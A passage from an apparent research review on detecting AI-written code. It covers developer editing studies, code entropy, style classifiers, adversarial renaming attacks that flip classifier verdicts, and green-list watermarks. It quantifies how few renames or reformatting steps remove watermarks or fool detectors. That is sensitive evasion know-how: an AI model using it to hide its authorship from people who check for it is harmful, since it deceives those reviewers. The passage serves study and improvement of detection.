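Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked code completions after developers accepted them. The researchers used an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second. Their dataset, DECODE, contains 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers and 20 models, and three quarters of the pairs are in Python.

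Developers mostly kept a completion nearly whole or deleted it. They abandoned 31% of completions within 15 minutes. In 36% of cases, they had added less than 5% of the final code.

The 36% figure doesn't reflect every kind of edit, because the measure counts only characters that the developer added. Characters typed over existing ones count as replacements, so renaming `line` to `rows` would add nothing. In the other 64% of cases, the developer added more, sometimes a great deal. The median completion was 97 characters long, but the median distance between the first version and the last was 329 single-character changes. Many developers evidently kept building around the code they had accepted.

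The sharp split between keeping and deleting may also be partly an artefact of the method. To make sure they were still following the same piece of code, Liang and colleagues discarded versions whose automatic similarity score fell below a threshold, except for complete deletions. This removed some of the heavily rewritten completions, which would have fallen between the two extremes.

They also used a language model to classify each saved version, or snapshot, by the type of edit. It agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample of 120 pairs. The four types add up to 89% of the snapshots:

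| Type of edit | Share of snapshots | What it includes | Matching edits to `load_prices` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing functionality | 56% | New methods, different logic, new calls | Logging, helper function |
| Improving quality | 14% | Formatting, comments, syntax fixes | Formatter, deleting comments |
| Customising | 10% | Renaming, changing fixed values | Renaming, constant and message |
| Removing | 9% | Deleting the completion or commenting it out | None |

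Renaming, reformatting and tidying comments belong to the two types of edit that together make up 24% of snapshots. More than half of the snapshots changed what the code does. A detector test that uses only behaviour-preserving transformations therefore leaves out the most common type of ordinary edit. However, these are shares of snapshots, and a developer who worked on one completion for a long time contributed many of them.

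DECODE covers only completions that developers accepted, from models released up to early 2025. Two other studies looked at tools that take instructions in plain language. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, analysed a month of logs from a tool that Google's developers use to change a selected piece of code. The developer's next action after accepting a change was deleting something in 32.9% of cases, typing in 28.7% and giving the tool another instruction in 11.9%. Liang and colleagues cite this as showing that developers edited the code directly 62% of the time. But Nam and colleagues counted only actions that came within ten minutes and in the same part of the code, including deletions of a single character. Their total leaves out changes that developers accepted and never touched again, so the share of all accepted changes that people edited must be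 lower.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own. The data come from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had chosen to log their sessions. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines that the developer committed (saved to the project's history). The agent and the developer both contributed in 34%, and in the other 25% the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things.

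Of the lines agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit unchanged. People deleted 29.8%, and either the agent or the person overwrote the remaining 10.8%, so people reworked at most about a tenth of the agents' lines before committing. Few of the deletions were rewrites, since 92 of 100 deleted pieces checked by hand didn't reappear in the commit in any form. People working with agents therefore also commonly keep or delete code and only occasionally rework it. The survival rate is less stable, though. It was 44.3% in the first release of the data in April 2026, the figure Liang and colleagues quote.

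These sessions come from early adopters of one logging tool, and the data omits edits made after the commit and sessions where the developer abandoned everything the agent produced. Still, a good deal of AI-written code evidently enters projects just as a model wrote it, and a detector that worked only on unedited code could find some of it. But none of these developers had an obvious reason to hide their use of AI, so we can learn little from the three studies about what people do when a rule forbids it.

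### Why code leaves less of a trace

A detector needs places where a person and a model would choose differently, and code has fewer of them. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In the original function, a colon is almost certain to follow `for line in f`. If a model gives the colon a probability of 98% and one alternative the other 2%, the entropy is about 0.14 bits. The assistant had to choose a name after `def`, and if eight names were equally likely, the entropy would be 3 bits.

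*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the C loop `for(i=0;i<n;i++) sum+=array[i]`. Given the first few symbols, a person and a model will finish the line in much the same way, so the finished line is almost no help in telling who wrote it. Loops like this one are common in code, whereas prose rarely contains sentences as predictable as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog".

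In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) trained small language models on several languages and measured how surprising each token was, in bits. With a neural network, a typical Java token was about 4.3 bits less surprising than a typical English one. The gap was 3.6 bits for C and 3.4 for Haskell. Each bit is a factor of two in probability, so the typical Java token was roughly 20 times as likely, according to the model, as the typical English one. These models were tiny by current standards, but *WaterMod* (2025) also reports lower entropy when language models generate code than when they continue ordinary prose.

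Grammar explains only part of the repetition in code. When Casalnuovo and colleagues removed keywords, operators and punctuation and compared the names and values that were left, code was still more repetitive than English. They suggest that programmers stick to familiar forms because code is hard to read and write. English by language learners and technical writers showed similar repetition, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Thousands of programmers write `for line in f` when they read a file, and models trained on their code do the same. Within an existing project, human and model code are even more alike because, as Xu and colleagues note, the model imitates the code around it.

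Code also repeats itself within a single file. Giving the simplest model a memory for recent tokens made the five programming languages between 1.2 and 2.0 bits more predictable, but did not make English any more predictable. A programmer chooses a name such as `prices` once, and its later appearances are then easy to guess. A rename replaces that choice everywhere it appears.

Light edits change the parts of the code where the assistant had a choice. Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, measured entropy by token type and found it consistently higher for names and fixed values than for keywords, operators and brackets. The original `load_prices` has 69 tokens but only eight names that the assistant made up. The contributor replaced three of those names, along with the error message, one number and both comments. This changed a small share of the tokens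 but removed a large part of what a detector could have used.

People and models also lay out code differently, but software can erase that difference. *Between Lines of Code* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,000 human-written Python functions with versions by CodeLlama, an open-weight model. Spaces and line breaks showed the largest gap in predictability of any token type, because the model spaced its code more regularly than people did. A formatter imposes one layout on everybody's code, and many projects run one automatically on every change. Other habits would survive longer. For instance, the model wrote more error handling than people did, and the `raise` statement in `load_prices` is still there after all five light edits. CodeLlama is an old model, though, and newer ones may have different habits.

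Code is also easier to alter than prose. Suresh and colleagues note that one rename can affect a whole program, and that a user can add statements that do nothing. One of their transformations inserts a branch that runs only if a variable is unequal to itself. Each insertion changed more than 20% of a program's tokens on average, and edits like these can remove watermarks. An essay has no equivalent, because readers would notice sentences that served no purpose.

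Someone who rewords an essay has to reread it to check that the meaning has survived. Krishna and colleagues had to rely on an automatic similarity measure to judge their paraphrases. For code, a project's tests can check within seconds whether an edit broke something. Suppose a test loads a file with three prices and compares the result with the expected values. It would pass after the formatting, the deleted comments and the renaming, but might fail after the change of constant if one of the prices has more than two decimal places. The new error message would probably go unnoticed, because tests check only what somebody thought to test. Still, tests make it safer to edit quickly and heavily, even for someone who doesn't fully understand the code.

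### Reducing code to a standard form

A program's text has exactly one grammatical structure, because a computer has to be able to run it, whereas English sentences often have several. In "They saw the building with a telescope", an example from Casalnuovo and colleagues, either the people or the building may have the telescope. Software can therefore parse code reliably and reduce it to a standard form in which many versions of a program become identical, which makes code harder to disguise. Prose has no comparable standard form, and even close synonyms differ slightly in meaning.

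Plagiarism detectors for student programs already do this. They turn each program into a sequence of basic elements, such as "loop start" or "assignment", then look for long runs that two programs share. The sequence leaves out names, data types and values, so reformatting and renaming don't change it. After the first five edits, the sequence for `load_prices` would differ from the original in one place, at the logging call, even though ten of the function's twelve lines have changed or disappeared.

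Structural edits are harder for a detector to cancel out. The main example in *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) is a short Java function with a `for` loop that adds 1 to a number and prints it. A disguised version uses a `while` loop and does the addition inside the print statement. These two changes leave no matching run of three or more elements, so a detector that ignores shorter runs reports a similarity of 0%.

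Their tool, Nocte, undoes such changes before the comparison. It represents each program as a graph that records its syntax, the order in which its parts run, and the dependencies between statements. It then applies fourteen rewriting rules, such as turning every `for` loop into a `while` loop, until no rule applies. It also deletes statements that have no effect and puts independent statements into a fixed order. Both versions of the example end up as the same code.

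How well this works depends on how the code was disguised. Sağlam and Schmid tested two defences, one that standardises programs and one that joins up broken matches. They measured how far copied programs stood out from unrelated ones by the difference in median similarity. The defences increased that difference by up to 99.65 percentage points when software had inserted useless statements, up to 22 points when software had restructured the program, and up to 19 points when an AI model had rewritten it. Maisch and colleagues likewise conclude that AI rewriting remains a largely unsolved problem. Fixed rules can undo only the changes their designers anticipated, and a model that rewrites a function may choose a different approach altogether.

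These tools all compare one program with another. That suits a teacher who has a whole class's submissions, but a maintainer who suspects AI authorship usually has no original to compare with. If the assistant's provider stored its output, as Krishna and colleagues proposed for prose, a search over standardised code could find the contributor's function despite the renaming. It might also find many functions that other people wrote independently, since there are few sensible ways to read a file of prices. A match would be weaker evidence for shorter, more conventional code.

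Standardising the code first would be less useful for a detector that judges style. It would cancel the effect of the contributor's renaming, but only by removing all names, comments and spacing, which contain much of the evidence of AI authorship. The detector could then use only structural habits, such as how often the code checks for errors.

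## Detectors that judge finished code by its style

How much a light edit affects a style detector depends on which cues the detector uses and what code its developers trained it on.

### From prose detectors to code detectors

People first tried tools designed for essays. Wei Hung Pan and colleagues and Jian Wang and colleagues each found in 2024 that GPTZero and similar detectors often fail on code, as Orel and colleagues report in *Droid*. When Orel's team tested GPTZero themselves, it recognised only 53% of human-written samples as human and wrongly flagged the rest.

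Around the same time, researchers began to build detectors for code. GPTSniffer, one of the first, is a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, a small neural network pre-trained on programs and their documentation. Its developers trained it on human-written functions and ChatGPT's versions of the same functions. When Orel and colleagues ran GPTSniffer on their own, more varied samples without retraining it, it did worse than two detectors designed for prose. Its average F1 was 41 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 57 for GPTZero and 68 for Fast-DetectGPT.

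### The cues

The cues are easiest to see in a simple detector. In the SemEval-2026 Task 13 competition, teams trained detectors on 500,000 short programs, 91% of them in Python, then classified code that included other languages and kinds of project. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, started with about 30 measurable features, such as how deeply the code is nested. They kept the two that worked best, the share of lines that are comments and the share of verbs among the words in those comments.

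In the assistant's version of `load_prices`, two of the 12 lines are comments, and two of the 16 words in those comments ("Read" and "needs") are verbs. Once the contributor deletes the comments, both features are zero, as they are for any uncommented function written by a person.

The team added two rules. One flags any sample in which more than 30% of the lines look like ordinary text. It caught 10.3% of the AI training samples and 0.1% of the human ones. The other checks for a line containing only the name of a programming language, such as "python". Chatbots put this marker above the code they display, and users sometimes copy it along with the code. It appeared in about 5,000 of the 500,000 training samples, yet checking for it alone raised macro-F1 by five points over labelling everything human. Anyone who glanced at the code before submitting it would delete that line.

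Neural classifiers learn their own cues, which are harder to identify. The classifier in Chauhan and Nur's *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), for example, labeled a very short human function without comments as AI-written and a GPT-4 function with chatty comments as human. Yotkova and colleagues treat heavy commenting as a sign of AI, so deleting comments could help AI code get past one detector but make another more likely to flag it.

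Detectors based on token probability assume that machine-written code is more predictable than human code. Xu and colleagues tested six such detectors on files written entirely by recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. All six did worse than chance at ranking machine files above human ones, with AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.49, and none caught more than 1% of the machine files at a 1% false-positive rate. The machine-written files were, if anything, less predictable. One of the six, DetectCodeGPT, inserts spaces and line breaks and measures how the probability changes, building on the finding by Shi and colleagues that models space their code very regularly. It reached an AUROC of 0.669 on DroidCollection, the dataset from *Droid*, which contains code by older models, so the assumption seems to hold for some models and prompts but not others.

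### High scores on familiar code

DroidCollection has over a million samples from 43 models in seven programming languages, covering general-purpose software, solutions to programming contests, and research code. Orel and colleagues trained a classifier, DroidDetect, on it. The larger version distinguishes human from machine code with a weighted F1 of 99.4 on general-purpose code, 98.4 on contest solutions and 93.2 on research code. Weighted F1 averages the scores for each class in proportion to the class's size.

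Those scores depend on training on all three kinds of code. A version that Orel and colleagues trained only on general-purpose code scored 99.3 on other general-purpose code but 53.7 on contest solutions, roughly what guessing would get. Training only on contest solutions gave 98.3 on contest solutions and 49.6 on general-purpose code. Changing the programming language lowered scores less. A version trained only on Java averaged 90.3 across six languages, although one trained on JavaScript scored 69.0 on Python.

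The competition results showed the same pattern. The first two rows below are from Yotkova and colleagues, who fed the internal representations of existing code models into ordinary classifiers and tested the classifiers on 1,000 samples. The third row is from Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, and the fourth is from Chauhan and Nur. The last row is for a simple classifier by Yotkova and colleagues that uses the two comment features and a measure of syntax errors near the end of the file.

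| Detector | F1 on familiar code | F1 on test code |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 98.2 | 25.1 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.5 | 49.4 |
| CodeBERT | 99.4 | 35.3 |
| UniXcoder, with extra training for unfamiliar code | 99.3 | 84.5 |
| Three simple features | 64.8 | 63.9 |

The CodeBERT row gives plain F1 and the other rows give macro-F1. The CodeBERT classifier caught 88% of the AI samples in the test, but 78% of the samples it flagged were human-written. Chauhan and Nur's result is by far the best, but their reported test accuracy of 89.2% doesn't match their precision and recall figures, which imply about 85%. By those figures, the classifier flagged 24% of human samples.

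The threshold is part of the problem. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned a general language model with 27 billion parameters. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it scored 48.0 on the test, slightly below random guessing. When they flagged only samples that the model rated as AI with full confidence, it scored 69.8, which put it tenth of 81 entries. The model could still rank unfamiliar code by how likely it was to be AI-written, to some extent, but the 0.5 threshold no longer worked. A maintainer using a detector's default threshold could not easily notice this, because finding the right threshold requires samples whose authorship is known.

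AICD Bench, which Orel and colleagues assembled from two million samples by 77 models, is a similar test. Classifiers train on contest code in three languages and are then tested on new languages, new kinds of code, and both at once. Xu and colleagues quote a macro-F1 of 34.1 for the best classifier trained on its data, below the 45.7 for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general chatbot model with no training on the task, scored 62.3 on a small subsample when asked to reason before answering.

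Xu and colleagues also measured how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar data. Without training on DroidCollection, their detector caught 14.5% of the dataset's AI-involved files at 1% FPR. After training on it, the same design caught 94.0%. They conclude that most of what separates human from machine code in DroidCollection and AICD Bench is specific to how each dataset was generated. This weakens the case for the first premise, that code carries a trace of AI authorship. Models do leave something that a classifier can find, but much of it may come from the prompts, tasks and sampling methods the researchers chose. An open-source project's incoming code would match none of these datasets exactly, so a score near 99 on familiar data is weak evidence of how well a detector would work there, even before anyone edits the code.

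### Training a detector to withstand edits

If disguised code fools a detector, its developers can add such code to the training data. Orel and colleagues did this in *Droid* with model output made to look human. About half came from prompts telling a model to write like a person. For the rest, they fine-tuned models on 157,000 pairs of human and machine answers to the same tasks to make the models' output more like the human answers. GPTZero caught 10% of this code and Fast-DetectGPT 48%. Three older classifiers that the researchers retrained on DroidCollection caught between 51% and 67%. DroidDetect, whose training explicitly included such samples, caught 92%, and the larger version still classified 98% of human samples correctly.

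Models wrote all of this code and nobody edited it, so the result concerns imitation more than light edits. Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing light edits in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*. They started with CodeGPTSensor, a classifier that was about 97% accurate on Java functions and 99% on Python ones, and wrote a program called MIST that looks for small edits that fool the classifier.

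MIST makes two kinds of edit. The first renames variables and other identifiers, starting with those that most reduce the classifier's confidence when hidden. A code model suggests 40 replacements that suit the context, and MIST picks one at random. The second changes the code's structure but not its behaviour. It can turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, write `x+=y` as `x=x+y`, rearrange an if-else, or store a fixed value in a new variable first. MIST makes each structural change about as often as the resulting form appears in the opposite class of code, so AI code becomes more like human code. It keeps the edited versions that lower the classifier's confidence with the smallest changes, then edits and recombines them for further rounds.

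Renaming a single variable was sometimes enough to reverse the verdict. In one Java function, changing the loop variable `j` to `n` changed the verdict from AI-written, with 99.99% confidence, to human-written, with 99.95% confidence. MIST found edits that reversed the verdict for 54% of the Java functions and 60% of the Python functions that CodeGPTSensor had classified correctly. On average, the successful edits replaced only 9% of the names in Java and 6% in Python.

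Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on a mixture of 70% original and 30% edited samples. These are its results before and after:

| Test functions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AI functions caught before | AI functions caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, original | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Java, edited | 32.5% | 94.4% | 6.5% | 97.4% |
| Python, original | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
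| Python, edited | 26.0% | 96.9% | 69.4% | 97.9% |

The retrained classifier recovered almost all of its accuracy on edited code and lost none on the originals. This result is the strongest support for the counterargument that detectors can be trained to recognize AI-written code despite renaming and small structural changes.

The table also obscures a problem with false positives. MIST edited both human-written and AI-written functions, and the original classifier's precision and recall imply that it flagged almost every edited human function in Python as AI-written. Retraining brought this down to about 4%. In Java, the same calculation gives a rate of about 13% on edited human functions even after retraining, compared with about 3% on unedited ones. A project that wanted to avoid accusing honest contributors couldn't accept either the 4% or the 13% rate.

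MIST is also a harder test than ordinary editing in one respect. It queried the original classifier an average of 49 to 59 times before finding an edit that worked, whereas a contributor who renames variables to suit a project's conventions doesn't query the classifier at all. The near-total failure before retraining therefore overstates the effect of routine edits. The test is easier in other respects, because the training and test edits came from the same program and had fooled the old classifier, not the retrained one. Someone able to query the retrained classifier could run the search again and might find new weak points.

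Training a detector on one kind of edit only partly protects it against others. Yin and colleagues compared MIST with three other programs for generating such edits, training classifiers on the output of each and testing them on the output of all four. Accuracy was usually highest when the training and test edits came from the same program. Training on edits from the two simplest programs gave weaker protection against edits by MIST and its strongest rival. Training on MIST's edits transferred better, with accuracies of 96% and 99% on the rival's Python edits. But MIST never deletes a comment, reformats a file, splits a function or adds a new library, and all the AI code came from one April 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

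Chauhan and Nur tried a more direct defence against renaming. During training, they gave their classifier each program twice, once as written and once with every name, text string and number replaced by a generic placeholder, and penalised differences between the two outputs. If this training fully succeeded, renaming variables would not change the classification. They didn't test the classifier on renamed code, and leaving out the penalty lowered macro-F1 on familiar data by only half a point. The method also makes the classifier rely more on what the placeholders don't replace, including comments.

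### A score for every token

*From Tokens to Files* (October 2026), by Xu and colleagues, has the most detailed evidence on files that contain both human and machine code. Their detector starts from a small code model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose weights they leave unchanged. They add two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that shift the model's predictions. One adapter learns to predict the next token in about 6,000 machine-written files, and the other does the same for about 6,000 human-written ones. Each token then gets a score:

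$$s_t=\log p_{\text{AI}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{human}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The score is positive if the AI adapter gave the token a higher probability than the human adapter. Subtracting one from the other removes the effect of tokens that anybody would have written. For example, the colon after `for line in f` gets a probability near 1 from both adapters, so its score is close to 0. The AI adapter's probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than chance, while the difference gave 0.838.

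As an invented example of renaming, suppose the AI adapter gives the assistant's choice of variable name a probability of 30% and the human adapter gives it 10%. The name's score is ln(30/10), or about 1.1. If the contributor replaces it with a name that the AI adapter rates at 5% and the human adapter at 10%, the score falls to about −0.7. Later appearances of either name score close to 0, because both adapters can copy the name from further up, so each rename lowers the total by about 1.8. If the overall score is simply the average over all tokens, three such renames would lower it by about 0.08 in a function of 70 tokens, but by less than 0.01 in a file of 700. If real scores behave like this, the same number of renames threatens detection much more in short functions than in long files.

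Averaging also hides short passages of machine code, so Xu and colleagues added a second stage that divides the file into blocks of 8 or 16 lines. It calculates 88 features for each block, including the average token score and how that score compares with those of neighbouring blocks. A small network processes the blocks in order and estimates the probability that a model wrote or substantially changed each one. A similar network does this line by line. The detector then converts the probabilities to log-odds and averages them to score the file.

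### Results on mixed files

For the test, Xu and colleagues took 2,541 human files and had models produce AI-involved versions in six ways. In the first, one model summarised a human file as a specification, and another wrote a new file from the specification without seeing the original. These are the results for the simple average of token scores:

| What the model did | AI share of lines | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Macro-F1 |
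|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a file from a specification | 100% | 0.964 | 79.4% | 89.1 |
| The same, with models absent from training | 100% | 0.969 | 80.1% | 89.4 |
| Rewrote a human file it could see | 100% | 0.972 | 74.2% | 87.4 |
| Refactored parts of a human file | 33% | 0.810 | 31.3% | 63.1 |
| Completed a human file from its opening lines | 52% | 0.711 | 12.0% | 50.0 |
| Filled gaps in a human file | 45% | 0.601 | 5.7% | 45.3 |

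Labelling every file human would give a macro-F1 between 33 and 40, so the last two results are not far above that baseline. On whole files, though, the detector did well even on code from models it had not been trained on, which gives the first premise some support. Averaged over all six rows, it caught 47.1% of the AI-involved files, compared with 36.1% for DroidDetect after retraining on the same data. Xu and colleagues describe their numbers as an upper bound on performance in practice, because they used few models and prompts.

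They attribute the difficulty mainly to how much human text survives. That explains the large gap between the top three rows and the bottom three, but not the order within the bottom three. The refactored files kept the most human lines yet were the easiest of the three to detect. This may be because refactoring puts a person's code into the form the model tends to produce, whereas a model that fills a gap imitates the code on either side of it.

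Judging blocks of eight lines raised the share caught from 12.0% to 25.5% for completed files and from 5.7% to 11.2% for filled gaps, where the file average was weakest. It lowered the share by a few percentage points for files written from a specification. Detection still depended heavily on how much of the file was AI code. Across the three kinds of mixed file, the block version caught 11.3% of files in which under a fifth of the lines were AI code and 48.0% of those in which at least four fifths were.

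Even that last figure may be a poor guide to the case of the contributor who renamed variables. In Xu and colleagues' mixed files, the model added lines to existing human code and adapted to its names and layout. The contributor instead edited code that the model had written, so the unedited lines still follow the model's usual style. Such a file could be easier to detect than a mixed file with the same share of AI lines, but none of the six sets includes this kind of file.

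### Finding the machine-written lines

A reviewer might want to know which lines a model wrote. HybridCodeAuthorship, the dataset of Python files by Patterson and colleagues, allows a direct test of whether detectors can identify those lines. It contains about 2.8 million lines, of which models wrote 17%, often only two at a time. The files come from open-source projects, so the code is closer to everyday software than contest solutions are.

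The best line-level F1 that Patterson and colleagues reported was 56. AIGCode Detector, a version of DetectGPT for code, scored this on trivial lines such as lone brackets. The best result on lines with real content was 53. Xu and colleagues later reported 62.5 with their line-by-line network, without training it on this dataset.

The apparent improvement is hard to interpret. In several of Patterson and colleagues' results for AIGCode Detector, F1 is lower than both precision and recall, which can't happen when F1 is calculated for a single class. They probably averaged the scores for human and AI code, while Xu and colleagues report F1 for AI code alone. On that measure, flagging everything would score 67 if half the samples were AI. The network that scored 62.5 had an AUROC of 0.589, which Xu and colleagues call near chance, and it found 10.6% of the AI code at a 1% false positive rate.

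The same network did better when it combined the weak evidence across a whole file. It reached an AUROC of 0.786 at telling files with some AI code from purely human ones, although it caught only 19.1% of the mixed files at a 1% false positive rate. A maintainer might therefore get a useful hint that a model had worked on a file, but the specific lines the network highlighted would be little better than guesses.

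### The tests closest to a light edit

Xu and colleagues also changed what information their detector could use, which gives some idea of how it would cope with reformatting and deleted comments. To test formatting, they altered the files in two ways and had the detector score them again without retraining. The milder version unified line endings, removed trailing spaces and collapsed runs of blank lines. The harsher version also deleted all indentation and every blank line, and reduced any other run of spaces to one.

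Average AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.828 after the mild version and to 0.802 after the harsh one. On files written from a specification, it fell from 0.964 to 0.925. A separate classifier that used only whitespace features had an average AUROC of 0.600, so layout clearly isn't the main thing that separates human from machine files here. A real formatter instead imposes a standard layout and may also change quotation marks or line breaks, but a detector that can work without any layout should still cope reasonably well with a standard one.

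Comments matter a great deal at 1% FPR, where leaving them out of the score cut TPR from 47.1% to 21.4%. Scoring only the tokens classed as code, a narrower set than all non-comment tokens, gave 6.4%, while scoring only comments gave 22.9%. Xu and colleagues scored complete, unedited files and then dropped tokens from the average, so the comments were still part of the adapters' context when they predicted the surrounding code. Deleting the comments from the files would remove that context too, which could make detection better or worse.

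Leaving out the comments lowered AUROC no more than the harsh formatting test did. Xu and colleagues report only AUROC for formatting, so the loss at a strict threshold could be minor or as serious as the loss from leaving out comments. Their ablations don't test renaming. Yin and colleagues did test it, but with edits aimed at a particular classifier and with code from a much older model. No detector here has results for all three of the contributor's likely first edits: running a formatter, deleting comments and renaming variables.

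### Edits made by people

None of these studies ran a detector on AI-written code that a person had then edited. Yin and colleagues used software to imitate human edits. Xu and colleagues had models change human code, as did Patterson and colleagues, and the human-looking samples in *Droid* came straight from models. Beemo's results for prose are a reason not to assume that simulated edits can substitute for real ones, although its annotators rewrote far more than light editing involves.

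A researcher could run the same detector on the before and after versions in DECODE, an existing dataset by Liang and colleagues, and count how many it catches each time. The main obstacle is that the completions are short, with a median of only 97 characters. When Chauhan and Nur cut their samples from 512 tokens to 64, macro-F1 fell from 99.3 to 94.6 even on familiar data, and 97 characters is shorter than 64 tokens. The longer passages that coding agents wrote in the SWE-chat sessions might be more suitable.

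Such a test would need a threshold set on human code from the same projects, because thresholds transfer poorly. It would also have to report results for each type of edit separately, since a detector that withstands renaming might still fail when comments are removed. It should also include human code that people had edited with the same reformatting and renaming. Otherwise, a detector that flags edited code regardless of who wrote it could appear to withstand editing.

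## Watermarks placed in code as it is generated

Style detectors rely on accidental differences between AI-written and human-written code, which vary with the model, the prompt and the kind of code. With a watermark, the provider chooses the pattern and can calculate how often it would appear by chance. But most of the pattern has to go into the names, values and comments that light edits change.

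### The green list

Most watermarks for generated text build on the design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. It changes only how the software picks each token, so the provider doesn't have to retrain the model. For every token, the software goes through five steps:

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next.
2. A hash function turns the previous token and a secret key into a number, which seeds a random number generator.
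3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, then converts all the scores into probabilities.
5. It draws the next token from those probabilities and starts again with a new pair of lists.

Setting δ to 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If the assistant is choosing among eight equally likely variable names, two of them green, its chance of picking a green one rises from 25% to 71%. A person who doesn't know the key will pick green tokens only about as often as expected by chance, a fraction γ of the time.

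Anyone with the key can rebuild the list for each position in a finished text and count the green tokens, without running the model. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

An unmarked text would contain about γT green tokens by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. If the colours of the tokens are independent, an unmarked text scores above 3 about once in 740 and above 4 about three times in 100,000. Being able to calculate these rates is an advantage over style detectors, whose thresholds depend on samples of human code and transfer poorly to new projects.

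The assumption of independence fits code poorly because code is so repetitive. If `range` happens to be green after `in`, and a program contains that pair ten times, the check counts one coincidence as ten green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

### How much an edit has to remove

Take two marked pieces of code in which 40% of the tokens are green, with γ at 0.25 and a detection threshold of 3:

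| | 300 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Green tokens expected by chance | 75 | 25 |
| Standard deviation | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Green tokens found | 120 | 40 |
| z | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Excess over chance | 45 | 15 |
| Green tokens needed to pass the threshold | 98 | 38 |
| Loss that hides the mark | 23 | 3 |

To avoid detection, an edit has to remove about half of the excess green tokens from the longer piece but only a fifth from the shorter one. At a constant share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so short functions fall below the threshold first. With 40% green, a function needs just over 75 tokens to pass the threshold. The assistant's version of `load_prices`, at 69 tokens, would score about 2.9 and go undetected even before the contributor edited it.

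Replacing a token can also turn the next one red, because each green list depends on the preceding token. In `for line in f`, the list for `in` depends on `line`. If the contributor renames `line` to `row`, the detector builds a different list for `in`, and `in` then has only a 25% chance of being green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that someone who knew the lists could make as many as 400 tokens red by changing 200.

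A contributor who doesn't know the lists weakens the watermark less with each edit. An isolated replacement lowers the chance of green from 40% to 25% for both the new token and its neighbour, an average loss of 0.3 green tokens. At that rate, hiding the mark would take about 75 scattered replacements in the longer piece but only about seven in the shorter one. For comparison, the three renames in `load_prices` changed eight tokens.

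But light edits mostly change names and values, which hold a disproportionate share of the excess, so replacing a name probably removes more of it than this average. The neighbouring token often loses less, because a nearly forced token like `in` carried little of the mark.

### Marking only the uncertain tokens

The low entropy of code causes two problems for a green list. The first is that the watermark can break the code. After `for line in f`, the colon has a 98% probability and one alternative has 2%. If the colon is red and the alternative is green, a δ of 2 raises the chance of the wrong token from 2% to 13%, and a missing colon stops a Python program from running. The second is that the watermark adds very little signal at that position. Averaged over all possible red and green lists, the chance of a green token there rises only from 25% to about 27%.

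Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw the effect on detection even in prose. They detected the watermark in 98.4% of 200-token passages in the style of news articles, and the passages they missed were typically ones the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word. By the same logic, a function that a model copies from a well-known library would carry very little of the watermark, so watermarks are weakest in the cases that matter most for copyright.

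Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, proposed a scheme called SWEET that leaves predictable tokens alone. At each step it calculates the entropy of the next token, and it boosts the green list only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector recalculates the entropies and uses only the uncertain tokens for G and T. These are the results with StarCoder, an open-weight code model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests:

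| Scheme | Programs that pass the tests | AUROC | TPR at under 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 33.4% | – | – |
| Green list on every token | 29.6% | 0.822 | 40.2% |
| SWEET | 32.6% | 0.943 | 83.5% |

SWEET did less well on two other sets of Python problems. When Lee and colleagues allowed the watermark to reduce the number of working programs by about a tenth, SWEET caught 59.0% of the AI programs in MBPP, a set of basic exercises, and 38.4% in DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks. The human-written solutions in the three sets average 57 tokens. On problems that require writing a whole class, where solutions average 352 tokens, SWEET caught 92%.

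The detector needs the model, or a closely related one, to recalculate the entropies. It also works best with the original prompt, which a maintainer would rarely have. Replacing that prompt with a few generic ones lowered AUROC, though SWEET still did better than applying a green list to every token.

SWEET's solution to the entropy problem makes renaming more damaging. Lee and colleagues found that variable names make up a large proportion of the high-entropy tokens, and that AUROC fell to about 0.8 when they renamed every variable in 273 marked programs. In a later test reported in *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), SWEET detected only 21% of marked programs after random renaming. One reason is that renaming can turn a two-token name into a five-token one, which shifts the groups of tokens the detector examines. SWEET also failed after Black, a Python formatter, was run on the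 code.

### The first study of light edits

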